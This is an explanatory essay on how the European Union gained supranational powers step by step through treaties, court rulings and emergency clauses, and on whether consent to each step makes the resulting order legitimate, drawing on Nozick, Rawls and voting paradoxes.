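# The European Union's democratic deficit and the step-by-step growth of global authority

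## How the European Union acquired its powers

The European Union is a group of 27 states that make much of their law through common institutions, including rules on trade, farming, competition and the environment. Most of them also share a currency. The Union's laws bind every member state they cover, even those whose governments voted against them. Such power, held by a body above states, is called supranational authority. The Union acquired it in steps, under treaties that came into force between 1952 and 2009. *A Union of law* (2012), a chart by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, shows that governments negotiated and signed these treaties and national parliaments ratified them. A few states also held referendums, but no one ever asked Europeans as a whole whether they wanted the system that the treaties together created.

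The European Union's *Founding agreements* page states that everything the Union does rests on treaties that all members approved "voluntarily and democratically". This seems accurate as a description of the separate treaties. The dispute is over whether approval of each treaty makes the resulting order legitimate if nobody ever agreed to the whole. One name for this process is unchosen consolidation, in which authority concentrates through a series of deliberate decisions, but the resulting order is never itself one of the options.

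"Legitimate" has two senses, and people who mix them tend to argue past each other. An authority is legitimate in the first sense if it has the right to rule, and in the second if the people under it believe it has that right. An honestly elected government may have the right even though half the country thinks it stole the vote, and a usurper lacks it even if his subjects believe he has it. Surveys can measure the belief, but establishing the right requires an argument. Legality does not settle the matter either, since a critic can grant that parliaments ratified every treaty lawfully and still deny that Europeans ever consented to the result.

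People now ask the same question about international agreements that AI systems would carry out or police. If governments signed a series of these agreements, each narrow and voluntary, the systems enforcing them might together hold an authority over states that nobody had proposed.

### Coal and steel

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. Armies depended on coal and steel, and Schuman argued that merging these industries would make war between the two countries physically impossible. He asked for action on this one limited point because Europe, he said, would not be made "all at once, or according to a single plan", but through practical achievements that first created solidarity in fact.

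In the full text on the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* page, Schuman called the pooling of coal and steel a first step towards a European federation. He said that the High Authority's decisions would bind the member countries and that the treaty would go to their parliaments. The European Commission's *Founding treaty of EU's predecessor turns 75* (2026) still describes the coal and steel market as an experiment that could spread to other parts of the economy and end in a political Europe. The declaration does not support the view that integration happened by stealth, since anyone who followed the news in 1950 could know the general aim. But nobody could know the result in any detail, because Schuman had ruled out a single plan. A deputy who voted for the first treaty could endorse the aim and a first step, but not today's order, which did not exist even as a draft.

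Six states (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, and it came into force in July 1952 for a term of fifty years. It covered only coal and steel, but it created a new kind of power. Under the terms in Dipublico's English copy, *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, the High Authority had nine members, who could neither seek nor accept instructions from any government. They decided by majority, and their decisions were "binding in all their details". The governments promised to respect the "supranational character" of the members' work. As checks on the High Authority, states could ask a court of seven judges to annul a decision, and an assembly of delegates from the member countries could force all nine members to resign by a two-thirds vote.

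### The European army

A second project ran alongside the first but failed. The Korean War made West German rearmament look urgent, and in October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. The six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952 and planned a political community to go with it. By the time the treaty reached the French National Assembly in August 1954, four of the six had ratified it and Italy was waiting for France to act.

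On 30 August the deputies voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that allowed them to reject the treaty without debating it, as CVCE's *Debates in the National Assembly on 30 August 1954* explains. They never voted on the treaty itself. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had refused to stake his government on the outcome, and he and his cabinet abstained, according to Time's *France*. The veteran Radical Édouard Herriot told the chamber that the Defence Community would mean the end of France, according to *FINAL VOTE*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

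France refused to ratify the EDC Treaty even though it had proposed the plan itself. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* emphasizes that Communists and Gaullists, who agreed on little else, both saw the treaty as an unacceptable surrender of sovereignty, and that many people who remembered the occupation found any German army intolerable. The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol, of the European University Institute, adds three reasons. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so the threat that had prompted the plan seemed to be receding. The French elections of 1951 had strengthened the plan's opponents. West German negotiators had also removed the clauses that discriminated against their country, and those clauses had been a good part of the plan's appeal in Paris.

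*European Integration*, a Cambridge University Press chapter that treats the Union as a model for global institutions, takes roughly the usual view that small steps succeed where large ones fail. It recounts that after 1954 the six concluded that they would have to proceed with less ambitious aims. That view seems broadly right, although the Defence Community also covered a single sector. Its difficulty was that nobody could present an army as a technical matter, so the deputies argued about the survival of the state in a way they had not over steel. And if Mourlon-Druol is right about the timing, the same treaty might have fared better in 1952, in which case the size of the step explains only part of the defeat.

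The refusal also failed to prevent West German rearmament, which many of the deputies feared most. West Germany rearmed through NATO and a looser body called the Western European Union. Mourlon-Druol judges that it gained much more this way than it would have under the rejected treaty.

The six returned to economic integration at Messina in June 1955, where their ministers discussed a customs union and atomic energy. In March 1957 their governments signed the Treaties of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community and a separate atomic energy community. Joining states one practical task at a time is known as functional integration, and it worked quickly for trade. The members had abolished customs duties among themselves by July 1968, eighteen months ahead of schedule. The coal and steel treaty ran for fifty years, but a clause in the Rome treaties gave them no end date. The European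 Parliament's *The historical development of European integration* (2018) credits that clause with giving the Rome treaties a quasi-constitutional status.

### The treaties since 1951

Each later treaty either added a field in which states agreed to decide through common institutions, known as a pooled competence, or made it easier to act in an existing one.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Main power added |
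|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1951 | 1952 | Binding decisions on coal and steel |
| Rome | 1957 | 1958 | A common market, with common policies on external trade, farming and transport |
| Single European Act | 1986 | 1987 | Majority voting to complete the internal market; powers over the environment and research |
| Maastricht | 1992 | 1993 | A single currency and central bank; cooperation on foreign policy, policing and justice |
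| Amsterdam | 1997 | 1999 | Common lawmaking on asylum, immigration and external borders |
| Nice | 2001 | 2003 | Majority voting on 27 further matters, ahead of enlargement to the east |
| Lisbon | 2007 | 2009 | Majority lawmaking on police and criminal justice; a legally binding charter of rights |

A table of treaties leaves out some important changes made through smaller acts, such as the 1970 decision that gave the Community its own revenue and the 1976 act that introduced direct elections to the European Parliament. It also leaves out powers that grew without a new treaty, as one policy led to another and the Court of Justice issued rulings that expanded them.

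Some steps began over the objections of member governments. In Milan in June 1985, the heads of government voted seven to three to call the conference that produced the Single European Act. The three opponents could still veto the outcome, since every member had to sign and ratify the treaty, but they could not stop the negotiation from starting.

The way leaders described a step could matter as much as its content. The single-market programme of the 1980s promised a Europe without controls at its internal frontiers. Removing those controls creates a need for a common immigration policy, although states can drop border checks and still argue for years about whom to admit. *European Integration* goes further and treats the two as the same thing, but says that a common immigration policy would have been harder to sell. At Amsterdam in 1997, the governments brought immigration and asylum under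 common lawmaking. The chapter presents this choice of promise as good tactics, but a critic could argue that people who welcomed open borders had not agreed to common lawmaking on immigration and asylum.

Plans to redesign the whole system at once did much worse than step-by-step additions. In the early 1960s a committee under the French diplomat Christian Fouchet twice failed to find a plan for political union that all six governments would accept, even though he had left out anything federal. In February 1984 the European Parliament adopted, by a large majority, a draft treaty by the Italian federalist Altiero Spinelli that would have given Europe a two-chamber legislature like a federal state's, but the governments would not accept it. The governments later signed a full Constitution for Europe, then abandoned it after French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The Lisbon Treaty adopted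 most of its substance as amendments to the existing treaties.

Of today's 27 members, 21 joined after the founding, from Denmark and Ireland in 1973 to Croatia in 2013, and each had to make a single decision on everything built up to that date. Norwegians voted against joining before the 1973 enlargement. The claim that nobody ever chose the accumulated order is therefore only partly true. It holds for the six founding states and for Europeans taken together, but for states that joined later it holds only for what the Union has added since they joined.

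### Who does what

CVCE's *V. The institutions* traces four of the Union's seven institutions to the founding treaties: the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the Court of Justice. The easiest way to see how they work together is to follow a law through them.

The Commission, which descends from the High Authority and has one member from each state, proposes laws. Under the ordinary procedure, a proposal becomes law only if both the Parliament and the Council of the European Union accept it. Citizens elect the Parliament directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. The Commission then oversees the law's execution, manages the budget and checks that member states comply. If a state does not, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can issue rulings that bind governments and impose penalties, according to *European Union*, a guide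 from the Greek regional government of Attica. The Court also interprets Union law so that it means the same thing in every member state.

The European Council is a different body from the Council. It brings together the presidents and prime ministers of the member states, usually four times a year. It sets the Union's general direction but passes no laws. It also proposes a candidate for President of the Commission, whom the Parliament then elects. It began in 1974 as an informal gathering and became a full institution only in 2009, according to the European Union's *European Council* page. The European Central Bank in Frankfurt, which dates from the Maastricht Treaty, runs monetary policy for the countries that use the euro.

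### Unanimity and qualified majority

Member states decide in two main ways. Under unanimity every government has a veto. This still governs foreign and security policy, and it governs the treaties themselves, which change only if every member agrees. Most ordinary law now passes by qualified majority, which the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page puts at about 80% of all Union legislation. Two conditions must hold at once:

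- at least 55% of member states vote in favour, which today means 15 of 27;
- those states contain at least 65% of the Union's population.

Opponents can therefore block a law if there are at least four of them and they represent more than 35% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the Union's foreign policy chief, the first threshold rises to 72% of states, or 20 of 27.

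Governments fought over majority voting long before it became routine. Under the Treaty of Rome, several fields were due to move from unanimity to qualified majority voting in 1966. France, which also opposed Commission proposals on farm finance, stopped attending the main meetings, a policy known as the "empty chair". It returned after the Luxembourg Compromise, in which the six members agreed to seek solutions acceptable to all whenever a member's vital interests were at stake. In practice this worked as a veto, and it slowed common decisions for years. Majority voting came back with the Single European Act and spread with each later treaty. By the time the Lisbon Treaty took effect, the ordinary legislative procedure, with its majority vote in the Council, covered 73 policy areas. The treaty also lets governments switch certain fields from unanimity to majority voting without negotiating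 a new treaty.

Majority voting changes what a state agrees to. In 1957 a government could read the list of tariffs it was promising to abolish. When a government loses a Council vote today, its country did agree to the voting rule, at Maastricht or Lisbon or when it joined, but it did so before seeing the matters the rule would be used to decide.

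## How authority grows without a decision to create it

The treaties account for only part of the growth in the Union's powers. Judges added some powers, and governments added others by finding new uses for old clauses or by repairing shared schemes in an emergency. Whether this counts as unchosen consolidation depends on exactly how that term is defined.

The term applies when three conditions are met. First, power over several states concentrates in common institutions. Second, every step is taken with legal authority, as when a parliament ratifies a treaty or a court decides a case. Third, nobody entitled to decide for the whole group ever faces a choice between the resulting order and an alternative. The definition doesn't depend on whether the order is good or whether people would have chosen it if asked.

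Conquest fails the second condition. Napoleon put much of Europe under one authority, but the states he absorbed did not take the steps themselves. Secret imposition also differs, because the people who take the steps do not know what they are agreeing to, whereas Schuman announced on the first day that his aim was a federation. Open delegation is harder to distinguish from the European case. When the British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, members could read the whole arrangement in the bill. Each European treaty was also an open delegation in this sense. The European case differs only because later steps changed the effect of earlier ones, so even a careful reader of any single treaty could not have worked out the final arrangement.

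### Spillover

The American political scientist Ernst Haas studied the first years of the European Coal and Steel Community in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He argued that integrating one part of an economy creates pressure to integrate the next, which he called spillover. For example, a common market in coal works badly if transport stays under separate national rules. Firms and officials who run into such problems can either extend the common rules or give up some of the benefits of the common market.

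Rail freight was an early case. The six states removed most barriers to trade in coal and steel in 1953, but their railways still charged as if a new journey began at each frontier. Rates per kilometre fell with distance, so anyone sending freight across a border paid the expensive opening rate twice. These charges had some of the same effect on trade as the old tariffs, and in 1955 the governments agreed on through rates for international journeys.

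Haas gave political behaviour at least as much weight as economics. Trade unions, employers and parties learned that the High Authority could help or hurt them, so they organised to influence it, and some that had once opposed integration came to want more of it. The West German Social Democrats, for example, voted against the coal and steel treaty in 1952 but for the Treaties of Rome in 1957.

Spillover explains why demand for further integration appears, but not whether governments will meet it. When unsold coal began to pile up in 1958, the High Authority asked the governments to let it set production quotas under the treaty's crisis clause. They refused, and each country dealt with its own mines.

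### Two court rulings

The Court of Justice extended the Community's authority in a different way, by deciding what the existing treaty meant. In 1960 the Dutch haulage company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8%, up from 3%. The Treaty of Rome forbade members to raise customs duties on each other's goods. Under ordinary international law this was a promise between governments, and a company harmed by a breach usually had to rely on a government to complain. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court whether the company could rely directly on the treaty.

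Three of the six governments argued that people could not enforce the disputed treaty provision in national courts, and the Court's legal adviser agreed. In February 1963 the Court held that they could. It reasoned that the treaty had created a new legal order whose subjects included citizens as well as states. It also noted that the treaty let national courts refer questions to the Court, which would make little sense if citizens could never invoke Community law in those courts. The rule that people can enforce sufficiently clear treaty provisions in national courts is known as direct effect.

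Direct effect left open what a judge should do when a national law contradicted the treaty. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the industry, and argued that the nationalisation law breached the Treaty of Rome. Italy's Constitutional Court had just held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the earlier one approving the treaty. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the Court of Justice held that the treaty prevailed even over later national laws, a principle now called the primacy of Union law. It reasoned that the states had permanently limited their sovereign rights, and that common rules would mean something different in each country if any parliament could override them.

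The treaty text stated neither rule. The Court's reading was defensible, since a common market would struggle if each member could exempt itself by passing a law. But half the governments that had signed the treaty rejected the first ruling's central claim before the Court made it. Deputies who voted to ratify the treaty in 1957 approved a ban on new tariffs. Six years later, although the ban's wording had not changed, a company could enforce it against the deputies' own governments.

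National courts have accepted the primacy of EU law with reservations. Governments wrote primacy into the Constitution for Europe in 2004, but after that text failed, they left it out of the articles of the Lisbon Treaty and mentioned it only in an attached declaration.

### Old clauses with new uses

Every Union law must rest on a treaty article that authorises it, known as its legal basis. The article also sets the procedure, including whether one government can veto the law and whether the European Parliament has a vote. The choice of article can therefore decide whether a law passes.

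Article 235 of the Treaty of Rome let the Council act when this was necessary to achieve one of the Community's aims and the treaty had not provided the power. At a summit in Paris in October 1972, the leaders agreed to use the article widely. Much of the Community's early environmental policy relied on it, more than a decade before the Single European Act gave the Community explicit powers over the environment. In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), the legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that this practice had left hardly any field clearly beyond the Community's powers. The European Court of Justice set a limit in 1996, when it held that the Community could not use the article to join the European Convention on Human Rights because such a large change required a treaty amendment.

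The clause survives as Article 352, which now requires Parliament's consent. It has always required unanimity in the Council, so the Council could not use it to bind a government against its will.

Article 122 offers less protection. It lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when energy or other products run short. Its second paragraph allows financial help for a state in severe difficulty. The Council acts by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, and Parliament has no vote. In *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp trace the article to a clause in the Treaty of Rome that covered only economic stabilisation, and say the article's scope has widened since Maastricht.

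For years the Council rarely used Article 122 TFEU, and two counts show that most uses are recent. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, counts five regulations between 2010 and 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers* counts 22 uses since 2009, 17 of them after 2020. Its total may be higher because it includes regulations that extended earlier ones.

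During the pandemic in 2020, the Council used the emergency article for a loan scheme to protect jobs and for the recovery fund, through which the Union could borrow up to €750 billion. The borrowing also needed a separate decision that all 27 states approved. During the energy crisis of 2022, the Council used the article to cap electricity producers' revenues and impose a levy on the surplus profits of oil and gas companies. Poland and the oil company Exxon challenged energy measures in court, though Kreilinger notes that Poland has withdrawn its case.

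In May 2025 the Council extended the article to defence. Its SAFE regulation offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for military equipment. Parliament supported the loans but sued over their legal basis. The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union C-560/25* (2025) reports Parliament's arguments that SAFE is industrial policy and belongs under Article 173, where Parliament would have had a vote, and that the Council did not adequately explain its choice. Parliament also asked the Court to keep SAFE in effect until it rules, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* page.

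A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog argues that an emergency clause cannot give enough democratic legitimacy to SAFE's structural, long-term decisions about European defence. Chieze's *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE* places the scheme between emergency solidarity and ordinary industrial policy. That seems fair, because the threat from Russia was urgent but arms factories take years to build. The Council could have started the loans under Article 122 and asked Parliament to vote on the rest.

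### The frozen Russian reserves

After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Union froze the Russian central bank's assets through foreign-policy sanctions, which all 27 governments had to renew every six months. Hungary had threatened to refuse. On 12 December 2025 the Council froze the same assets under Article 122 instead, through Regulation 2025/2600, although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. The assets were worth about €210 billion, including €185 billion held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels (Liboreiro, *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets*).

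The new legal basis reversed the effect of disagreement among governments. Under the old rule, the freeze would have lapsed if a single government withheld its consent. Now it continues until the Commission proposes to end it and a qualified majority accepts, so four states with more than 35% of the Union's population could keep it in place. Release requires that Russia has stopped the war, has paid reparations to Ukraine and no longer poses a serious risk to the Union's economy. The Commission must review the regulation every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

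The Council's legal argument is that if Russia recovered the money, it would probably spend it on the war and on sabotage and other hybrid attacks against member states, further damaging economies that the war had already hurt. Article 122 is worded broadly enough to make this arguable, since it mentions energy shortages only as an example. In a comment on Leichsenring and Popp's article, Bruno Striebel adds that the Court has allowed laws with other legal bases to pursue foreign-policy aims.

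Leichsenring and Popp accept that point but think it does not legally justify the freeze. Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union forbids the institutions to use their other powers to encroach on foreign policy, where unanimity protects each state. When a measure has several aims, the Court looks for the main one. The freeze is worded almost identically to the sanction it duplicates, and they see no reason why the same act should be treated as punishing Russia in one text and protecting the European economy in the other. They also point out that the earlier Article 122 measures on the war all had end dates, while this one has only a review.

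The critics seem to have the stronger case on the question of purpose. An anonymous senior diplomat told Liboreiro that the point of using Article 122 was to avoid renewing the freeze every six months. The freeze also blocked a peace plan by American and Russian envoys under which, as Fortune (2025) reported, the Union would have released the assets for use by Ukraine, Russia and the United States. But a weak legal basis does not make the policy bad. Leichsenring and Popp themselves consider support for Ukraine justified and say that governments that wanted to provide more had no realistic alternative. Just Security suggests a category of "unlawful but justified" emergency measures, which must respond to a real emergency, have broad support, protect vulnerable groups and be temporary. It judges a loan for Ukraine that does not use Russian assets favourably by this test, but the freeze would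 less easily meet the requirement to be temporary.

Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta did not oppose the regulation, but Kreilinger reports that they added a statement to the minutes saying it should set no precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Whether it becomes one now depends partly on the courts and partly on what other governments want in the next emergency.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either SAFE or the freeze. Hungary's action to annul the regulation appears in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026). The Russian central bank filed its own case on 27 February 2026, alleging violations of property rights, access to justice and the immunity of central banks, according to The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg*. The bank also argues that the Council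 needed unanimity. That case was still open on 6 October 2026, when the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reported that 12 member states, the Commission and the Union's foreign policy chief had won permission to support the Council.

In September 2026 the General Court, the lower of the Union's two courts, dismissed a Hungarian challenge to the use of income from the frozen assets for Ukraine's armed forces. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Common foreign and security policy (CFSP)* (2026), the General Court had no jurisdiction over a decision so closely tied to political and strategic foreign policy choices, so it did not rule on whether the freeze itself was lawful.

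The other judgment concerned climate laws that Poland said had needed unanimity because they were mainly fiscal or affected its energy supply. The Court of Justice rejected all seven of Poland's cases on 12 November 2026. *Treibhausgasemissionen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) holds that a law's legal basis depends on objective factors such as its aim and content, not on its likely effects, which judges could only guess at. That test could favour either side on the freeze, because the Council can cite the economic aim it wrote into the regulation and its opponents can cite the content, which looks like a sanction.

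### Repairing half-built schemes

Governments often create the need for new common powers by agreeing to only part of what a scheme requires. The political scientists Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier developed this idea in *Failing Forward?* (2016) to explain the euro, whose founders created a common currency without common supervision of banks. In their account, governments with different interests settle on the minimum that all of them will accept. The scheme works until a shock exposes the missing part. By then abandoning the scheme would do too much damage, so governments add just enough to end the emergency, which leaves another gap for the next shock to expose.

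Marco Scipioni (2018) found a similar pattern in migration policy. Five states agreed at Schengen in 1985 to remove controls at their shared borders, and the first controls disappeared in 1995. The states on the outer edge still had to guard the common frontier and usually had to process the asylum claims of people who entered through it. In 2004 the governments created a border agency, Frontex, but gave it few staff and little equipment of its own.

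More than a million people arrived in the Union in 2015, and several governments brought back checks at internal borders. The Union strengthened Frontex the next year and in 2019 approved a permanent corps of up to 10,000 border guards. Governments could not agree on how to share responsibility for asylum seekers, the more divisive part of the problem, until a reform in 2024.

Haas expected people who benefited from integration to ask for more of it. Failing forward can happen even if nobody wants more integration, because governments extend common authority when every other option looks worse. The theory fits Frontex well, but governments do not always move toward more common authority. Germany, for example, extended checks to all its land borders in September 2024, after the asylum reform had passed.

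### How much governments controlled

Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, argues that governments built the Union deliberately. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998) he examined five major bargains, from the Treaties of Rome to Maastricht. He argued that governments knew what they wanted, mostly commercial advantage for their own producers, and that those who needed a deal least got the best terms. Governments then gave powers to common institutions to hold one another to their promises. A French government that wanted export markets for its farmers, for example, needed assurance that West Germany would not back out later. In his view, the Commission and the Court seldom produced major results that governments had not intended.

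Paul Pierson had answered an earlier version of this argument in *The Path to European Integration* (1996). He accepted that governments dominate the bargaining and asked what happens in the years between bargains. Ministers face elections, so they give little weight to effects that will appear after they leave office. Common policies also interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and new governments inherit commitments they would not have made. By the time a government notices how far the result has moved from what it wanted, it needs the agreement of others to change that result.

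Equal pay is a good example of authority growing without a decision to create it. France insisted on an equal-pay article in the Treaty of Rome because its own law already required equal pay, and its manufacturers feared competitors who paid women less. The article had little effect for almost two decades. In 1976, in a case brought by the Belgian air hostess Gabrielle Defrenne, the Court ruled that workers could enforce it in national courts. In 1990 the Court applied it to occupational pensions, which could have cost employers billions. The governments responded at Maastricht with a protocol that contained the cost by limiting backdated claims but left the principle in place.

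If Moravcsik is right, integration did not happen without governments' knowledge. But changing governments struck the five bargains over 35 years, and each bargain settled only part of the result, so it could still be true that nobody chose the whole. Pierson's evidence supports the stronger claim that governments did not choose even all of the parts, since none had bargained for the pension ruling in 1957.

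The "empty chair" crisis counts against any theory that authority grows automatically. By 1965 trade among the six member states was rising fast, and farmers and manufacturers had a stake in common policies. Yet Charles de Gaulle, the French president, delayed routine majority voting for two decades with a boycott of about seven months. In a new preface to his book in 1968, Haas conceded that he had underestimated what a leader with strong national aims could do.

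De Gaulle could not stop all further integration. France's main farmers' union, which wanted the common farm policy, urged its members not to vote for him in December 1965, and he failed to win the presidency in the first round. France returned to the Council the next month, and the six member states finished their customs union early. The boycott also left the rulings of 1963 and 1964 intact. Weiler argues that governments tolerated these rulings, which bound them tightly to European law, because they could veto any new law. The Single European Act removed the veto for much of the internal market. The governments that signed it could have known what this meant, since the rulings were more than twenty years old, but they presented it to their parliaments mainly as a plan to complete the market.

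## Whether agreeing to each step is agreeing to the result

Someone could accept every detail of this history and still hold that the Union has the right to rule. The argument has three premises:

1. The people entitled to decide validly agreed to each step.
2. Valid agreement makes a step legitimate.
3. A series of legitimate steps yields a legitimate result.

If all three are true, it doesn't matter that nobody voted on the whole. People often reason this way about property. A farmer who bought twelve fields in twelve honest sales owns the farm, even though no seller offered a whole farm.

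The claim that each step was validly agreed fits the treaties better than it fits the court rulings. No parliament ratified the 1963 ruling on direct effect, so a defender of the claim has to argue that governments agreed to it indirectly when they gave the Court of Justice the job of interpreting the treaty.

An old objection to the claim that valid agreement makes a step legitimate is that the power being transferred may not belong to those who agree to transfer it. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature cannot pass its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated it. On that view, a parliament that ratifies a treaty may be giving away power that was never its own. Some constitutions address this objection by permitting such transfers in advance. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, for example, let the federation transfer sovereign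 powers to international institutions by statute. This seems a fair answer for a limited transfer like coal and steel, but a general permission granted in 1949 is weak evidence of how much power Germans were willing to transfer.

Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that legitimate steps add up to a legitimate result.

### A state that nobody intended

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick makes the best-known case for judging an arrangement by its history. His theory of property puts process ahead of outcome (Essential Scholars, 2023). If a stranger ahead of you in a queue pays for your meal, you are entitled to it even though you did nothing to deserve it. We therefore have to know how a distribution of wealth came about to know whether it is just.

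Nozick told a similar story about the state. Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, an extract from a book by the libertarian critic Murray Rothbard, lists its stages. People begin with rights but no government, and they hire private agencies to protect them. Clients prefer the agency that can best enforce their claims, so one agency comes to dominate each territory. It then forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable, which gives it a near-monopoly on force. Nozick called this an "ultraminimal state" because it protects only people who pay. The ban leaves outsiders less able to defend themselves, so the agency owes them compensation, which it can provide most cheaply by protecting them too. Once it protects everyone in the territory, it is a minimal state. Nobody set out to found it, and Nozick argued that no step violated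 anyone's rights.

If Nozick is right, an authority can be legitimate even though nobody chose it. That would help a defender of the Union, but the two cases differ in two important ways. The outsiders in Nozick's story never agree to join, so his argument depends on compensation as well as consent, and a state that loses a vote in the Council has no general right to compensation. He also thought his argument justified only a state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts, and the Union does far more than that.

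Nozick described how a much larger state could arise from voluntary exchanges, with people selling shares in themselves until everyone owned a share in everyone else. He meant the story to make such a state look unattractive. So he could accept that a series of free exchanges might produce a state most people would hate to live in.

The story of the minimal state is also hypothetical. John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, called it "as-if historical" in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), meaning that the process could happen but may never have. A hypothetical history can justify a real state only if the real history was about as free of coercion. The Union does better than most states here, because governments joined it by treaty, whereas many states' borders were settled by war.

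### Fair agreements that undermine fairness

Rawls thought a theory of justice should begin with the "basic structure", the way a society's main institutions fit together into one system. His reason bears on whether a series of legitimate steps produces a legitimate result.

If a society starts with a just distribution of property and permits only fair agreements from then on, wealth may still collect in a few hands over several generations. Rich families can then buy political influence and better chances for their children, and poorer people must accept whatever terms they are offered. The later agreements follow the same rules as the earlier ones, but the conditions that made the earlier ones fair no longer exist. A rule against fraud cannot prevent this, because it applies to one transaction at a time. Rawls concluded that a society also needs rules that keep restoring fair conditions,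 such as taxes on inheritance. He later compared them to the draft in professional basketball, which gives the weakest teams an early choice of new players so that any team can compete with any other the next season.

In Europe, the condition most at risk is the ability to refuse. A government negotiating over coal in 1951 could walk away and keep its own tariffs and currency, but one negotiating over bank rescues in 2012 from inside the euro had much less freedom to do so. Each agreement may have been fair when governments made it and still have made the next one harder to turn down.

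A defender can reply that the argument is still valid, because if a government signed a late treaty under unfair pressure, that treaty was not a legitimate step and the series was broken there. This is correct, but it makes the argument much less useful. Nobody can judge each late step on its own by checking signatures and ratifications, because its fairness depends on what all the earlier steps had done.

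*The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) discusses another of Rawls's objections to Nozick, that Nozick treated the state as one more private association, held together by a network of private agreements. Rawls thought citizens should instead be subject to a common public law that applies equally to everyone. The Treaty of Rome raises this problem in an unusual form, because governments made it as an agreement among themselves and the Court then read it as law that citizens could use against those governments. A procedure that is adequate for a trade agreement may not be adequate for something that works like a constitution.

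The blog post agrees with much of this but denies that a public law needs a founding act. Common rules that each person has reason to accept could develop gradually through courts, customs and private arbitrators, even without a legislature. That seems possible, and a defender of the Union could say the same about European law. But then the Union would be legitimate because Europeans have good reason to accept it as it now stands, and its record of ratified steps would at best be evidence that they do.

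Rawls wrote about a single society and left its relations with other societies for later, so his argument may not apply to treaties. Even if it does, it need not count against supranational authority. Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, uses Rawls's idea to ask whether conditions already require a just global institutional structure. If bargains between states were gradually making later bargains unfair, stronger common institutions might be the remedy.

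### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

Rawls worries that accumulated agreements become unfair, but they can also produce a result that nobody wants. The American economist Alfred Kahn saw this happen to the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York. It closed because travellers found it easier to drive, fly or take a bus on an ordinary day. The railway had been the only reliable way to travel in bad weather, and people might have paid to keep it, but each traveller was only choosing how to make one journey, and nobody asked them whether they would pay.

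Kahn (1966) argued in *The tyranny of small decisions* that when a hundred consumers each make a small choice, the market responds to the total, which those same consumers might have voted against. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he blamed the narrowness of each choice, since consumers are never asked to decide on the larger result.

The same thing can happen when people vote. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla decide on three steps by majority vote. Each of them gains 1 from two of the steps and loses 3 from the other.

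| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Carla | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Each step passes by two votes to one, and all three people end at −1. They would have unanimously rejected the three steps as a package. A majority vote counts how many people gain but doesn't measure how much the others lose, and at every step here the loser loses more than the two winners together gain.

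The three might still pass all three steps even if they saw the whole table in advance. Anna is better off with Step 1 than without it, whatever happens with the other steps, so she has a reason to vote for it. The three could promise each other to reject everything, but Anna and Ben would then each gain by breaking the promise and passing only Step 1. If the three passed every step and then repealed them all together, Anna and Ben could start again by passing Step 1.

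Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, analyse the voting pattern behind this example. Their simplest version has three voters and three offices. Each voter chooses Democrats for two offices and a Republican for the third, and no two voters choose a Republican for the same office. Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats. They also show that, with four offices and eleven voters, Democrats can win every race 6–5 even if nobody voted for four Democrats and the most common ballot was for four Republicans.

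They also found the paradox in real votes. In November 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 propositions, and not one of about 1.8 million ballots matched the winning combination. As they point out, this is unsurprising given more than 268 million possible combinations. Three propositions on bonds for environmental projects are a better test. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% had chosen that combination, while 26% voted for all three and 25% for none. The paradox also occurs in legislatures. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American trade agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both.

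The paper counts ballots and does not measure gains or losses. Brams and colleagues note that a combination with no votes could still be nearly everyone's second choice, so most voters might not swap it for another. The numbers for Anna, Ben and Carla rest on a stronger assumption, that all three would prefer to have taken no steps at all. Nothing in the paper suggests that this is common.

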